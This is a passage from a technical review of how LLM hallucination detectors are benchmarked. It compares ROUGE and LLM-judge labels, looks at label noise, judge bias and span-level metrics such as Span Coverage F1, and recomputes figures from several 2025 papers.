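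Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the labelling method affects detectors' scores. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets, and labelled the answers both with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. The published figures imply that 70 of these were wrong and that each method caught 67 of them, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. These 200 answers overstate ROUGE-L's usual error rate, because the researchers chose them to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed.

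The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets under both kinds of label. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalised entropy measures the model's uncertainty per word across several answers, and effective rank measures how widely its internal states spread.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
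|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Effective rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The choice of labels also affects which method scores highest. Semantic entropy has the highest average on both models with the judge's labels, but not on either model with labels based on ROUGE.

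*The Illusion of Progress* reports a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one dataset, where the AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31.5%. Perplexity still loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. With Llama, however, length-normalised entropy improves on all three datasets under the judge's labels.

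#### Length as a detector

ROUGE tends to label long answers as wrong, so a detector that responds to length will look good under ROUGE labels. EigenScore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and effective rank's is 0.76 and 0.80. Both detectors score much lower under the judge's labels. In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no facts, raised an AUROC on one dataset from 0.85 to 0.94 after one repetition and 0.96 after four.

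Length still helps detect hallucinations under the judge's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral. Of the five detectors in the table, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.73. On Llama, average length scored 0.72 and beat only effective rank. These results are a serious problem for complex detectors tested on short answers, but they don't show that length would work on biographies or summaries, where users often ask for a long text.

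Showing the model examples of the expected answer format also reduced the difference between results under the two kinds of label. With Llama, changing the labels lowered effective rank's AUROC by 17% without examples, but by only 4% with them. Some of the error in ROUGE labels therefore comes from how the model phrases its answers.

Replacing ROUGE with another automatic measure may not help. Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval, using the judge's labels as the standard, and ROUGE had the highest AUROC on both models. ROUGE therefore ranks answers fairly well, and a lower threshold might avoid many of the false alarms.

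#### Metrics that disagree with people and each other

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of automatic measure on conversations and question answering. It concludes that GPT-4 agrees best with human labels, with an average score of 0.74, and ranks a combination of several measures second, with 0.72. These scores are on different scales, because GPT-4's is an F1 averaged over both classes and the combination's is an area under the precision-recall curve.

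The paper also has fewer human labels than it implies, because two of its five comparison sets come from the part of HaluEval whose labels record what ChatGPT was told to write. On the three sets labeled by people, GPT-4 averages 0.77 and Critic, a small classifier trained on conversations, averages 0.78. GPT-4 leads overall because Critic scores about 0.5 on HaluEval, close to chance. The results therefore support using a judge such as GPT-4 across different tasks, but not choosing it over a classifier trained for the specific task.

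Correlations between the measures were mostly weak, and UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts on one group of datasets. The correct verdicts of UniEval and a version of BERTScore overlapped by more than 80% on two datasets, but this was because both measures labeled every response as hallucinated, and most responses in those datasets did contain hallucinations.

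Scoring methods also differ in how they treat refusals. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores on BERTScore but good ones from GPT-4 and Critic. Janiak and colleagues' judge counts every refusal as a hallucination. A cautious model can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on how refusals are scored.

### Language models as labellers

A judge looks at meaning, which avoids the worst failures of word overlap, but its mistakes are systematic. A detector that makes the same mistakes will seem more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring detectors on TRIVIA+ against labels from several sources:

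- A language model judged each answer.
- "Dissenting worker" labels take an annotator at random and substitute that person's labels wherever they differ from the final ones. The procedure can add more annotators to reach the desired noise level.
- "Dissenting labels" replace final labels at random with votes that went the other way.
- Random flips reverse labels without regard to what annotators thought.

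The table shows F1 under each set of labels.

| Labels | SelfCheckGPT, Claude | Judge with three examples | Judge with optimised prompt | Trained Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |
| Final human labels | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

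The judge given three examples scores 0.929 against the model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. The model's labels appear to come from the same judge without examples, since both use the same prompt and are 74.9% accurate. The 0.929 score therefore mostly shows that adding three examples rarely changes the judge's verdicts.

These labels would also put a perfect detector, one that matches every human label, in last place. F1 counts false alarms and missed errors equally, so it stays the same if predictions and labels swap roles. The plain judge has an F1 of 0.694 against the human labels, so a perfect detector would have an F1 of 0.694 against the judge's labels, which is lower than every score in the table.

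Chen and colleagues say that every kind of noise affects 15% of the labels, but a judge that is 74.9% accurate mislabels about 25%. They also describe results with the two kinds of dissent as similar to those with human labels. This is true of dissenting workers, who change no score by more than 0.014, but dissenting labels lower F1 by 0.03 to 0.06, nearly as much as random flips do.

#### Noise in the training labels

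The paper is inconsistent about whether the kind of label noise matters in training. The abstract says only that label noise hinders detection. The introduction says that noise that depends on the item, such as a judge's mistakes, hinders it significantly, in contrast to random noise, but the results section reports no significant difference between the two.

The trained Mistral's scores could support either statement. Its F1 is 0.663 with the final human labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 with each of the four noisy sets, so all four lower it by about the same amount. Its accuracy, however, is 72.7% with the human labels, 73.2% with random flips, and 68% to 70% with the other three noisy sets. With only 645 test answers, gaps of three or four points could be due to chance. None of the noise had much effect on prompted judges that see only a few labelled examples.

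#### When judges agree with people

Other studies report good agreement between model judges and people, but the items they checked were sometimes easier than average. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label answers to questions from the CoQA and SQuAD datasets. Three team members labelled about 100 examples from each dataset to check its labels. GPT-4o matched the human labels 81% of the time on CoQA and 85% on SQuAD, averaged over five prompts.

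However, the researchers kept only the examples on which all three people agreed. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.7% of the time on average. With three people and two possible labels, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does, so if $u$ is the share of unanimous items:

$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.807, \qquad u \approx 0.71$$

The check therefore left out the items people found hardest, about 29% of the total. If GPT-4o could only guess the majority's view on those, its overall agreement would be 72% on CoQA and 75% on SQuAD, about the same as the judge's accuracy on TRIVIA+. The true figures may be higher, since a judge probably does somewhat better than guessing on items people disagree on.

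*The Illusion of Progress* tested its judge on 200 selected answers, including many on which two labelling methods disagreed. The judge still agreed with people on about 86% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.72. Judges can therefore be good labellers for short answers with a known reference. Long documents are harder, and TRIVIA+ gives less reason to trust judges on them.

Bazarova and colleagues also filtered the answers before giving them to GPT-4o. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly, and as a possible hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was at most 0.3 and it did not contain the reference. GPT-4o then had to confirm the hallucination. Checking whether the answer contains the reference avoids the Canberra problem. But the procedure, as they describe it, leaves out correct answers worded differently from the reference and many partly wrong ones, which are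 the answers a detector is most likely to misjudge.

#### True additions and a judge's own knowledge

Judges have particular trouble with true statements that the source does not support. To study this, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built 1,336 test summaries for *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They started with correct summaries of news stories and added a short true or false description of a person or place to some of them. For a story set in Belfast, for example, the true description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America". Judges had to classify each summary as faithful, containing a true but unsupported statement, or containing a false statement.

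GPT-4o's average F1 over the three classes was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for guessing. Retrieving evidence from the article and a knowledge base separately raised it to 0.50. The researchers found that the judges' own knowledge biased their verdicts, and that their main weakness was handling true statements the source didn't support. A judge that recognises a statement as true may not check whether the source contains it.

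This matters for labels on benchmarks such as RAGTruth, where 13.5% of the marked spans may be true. But the errors in this test are induced, and some are very odd additions to a news summary. Confusing an unsupported true statement with a false one also lowers the three-way score, though either answer would be correct on a benchmark that measures only faithfulness.

### Characters, words and sentences

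Even with perfect labels, a detector's score depends on the unit being scored. Suppose only the year is wrong in "The museum opened in 1987 in central Lyon", and a detector flags everything from "opened" to "Lyon".

| Unit | Flagged | Wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with spaces | 30 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Words | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Names and dates | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sentences | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

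The scores cover about the same range as in the example from Belikova and Rykov, 0.27 to 1.00. A detector that scores 0.9 on sentences may therefore be worse at finding errors than one that scores 0.5 on characters.

When labels apply to whole sentences, annotators don't have to decide whether "1987", "in 1987" or "opened in 1987" is the error. Sentences also give detectors a common unit. Belikova and Rykov point out that assigning claim verdicts to sentences reduces the differences caused by how each detector extracts its claims.

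However, sentence scores don't show where in a sentence the error is. A detector that flagged only "central Lyon" would score 0 on characters but 1.00 on sentences.

Turning sentence labels into labels for smaller units requires guessing. GPT-4o labeled whole sentences in HalluRAG, a dataset of answers based on Wikipedia passages. To train and test a detector that works on single tokens, *CORTEX* (2026) marks every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. For the museum sentence, this would train the detector to flag "museum" and "Lyon" as errors too.

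The choice of unit also affects published comparisons. Yu and colleagues' detector judges claims but often highlights the whole sentence a claim came from. On RAGTruth-Enhance, measured in characters, it highlights 59% of the hallucinated text, twice as much as LettuceDetect, but only 40% of what it highlights is hallucinated, compared with 73% for LettuceDetect. Their character-level F1 scores are close, at 0.48 and 0.42, even though Yu and colleagues' detector highlights too much text and LettuceDetect highlights too little.

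#### Span Coverage F1

Annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had marked different text in the same Mu-SHROOM answer. In 22% of these pairs, both annotators marked the same number of spans, but one annotator's spans lay inside the other's. An exact-match score counts these pairs as complete disagreements.

They propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts any predicted span that lies entirely inside a marked one. If $P$ is the set of predicted spans and $G$ the set of marked spans, it combines two shares:

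$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{p \in P : p \subseteq g \text{ for some } g \in G\}|}{|P|}, \qquad R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\{g \in G : p \subseteq g \text{ for some } p \in P\}|}{|G|}$$

Precision is the share of predicted spans that lie inside a marked span, and recall is the share of marked spans that contain a predicted span. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

In the first two results columns below, one annotator acts as the detector. The reference is the text marked by most of the other annotators, or by at least one of them. In the last column, an artificial detector flags a single character inside each marked span.

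| Metric | Marked by most | Marked by anyone | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Character overlap | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The same annotators score worse on the first three metrics against a broader reference, but much better on Span Coverage F1, because more of their spans fit inside the reference.

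The new metric fails the stress test in the last column, where flagging one character per span covers only 3.1% of the marked text but gets a perfect score. The metric also penalizes spans that extend past the error. If the marked error is "1987", a detector that flags only the "9" scores 1, while one that flags "in 1987" scores 0, although the second would be far more useful to a reader. Developers who tuned a detector on this metric alone would have a reason to make its spans as short as possible.

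Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure of character overlap. Readers can then tell whether a detector with a low overlap score flagged the wrong text or too little of the right text.
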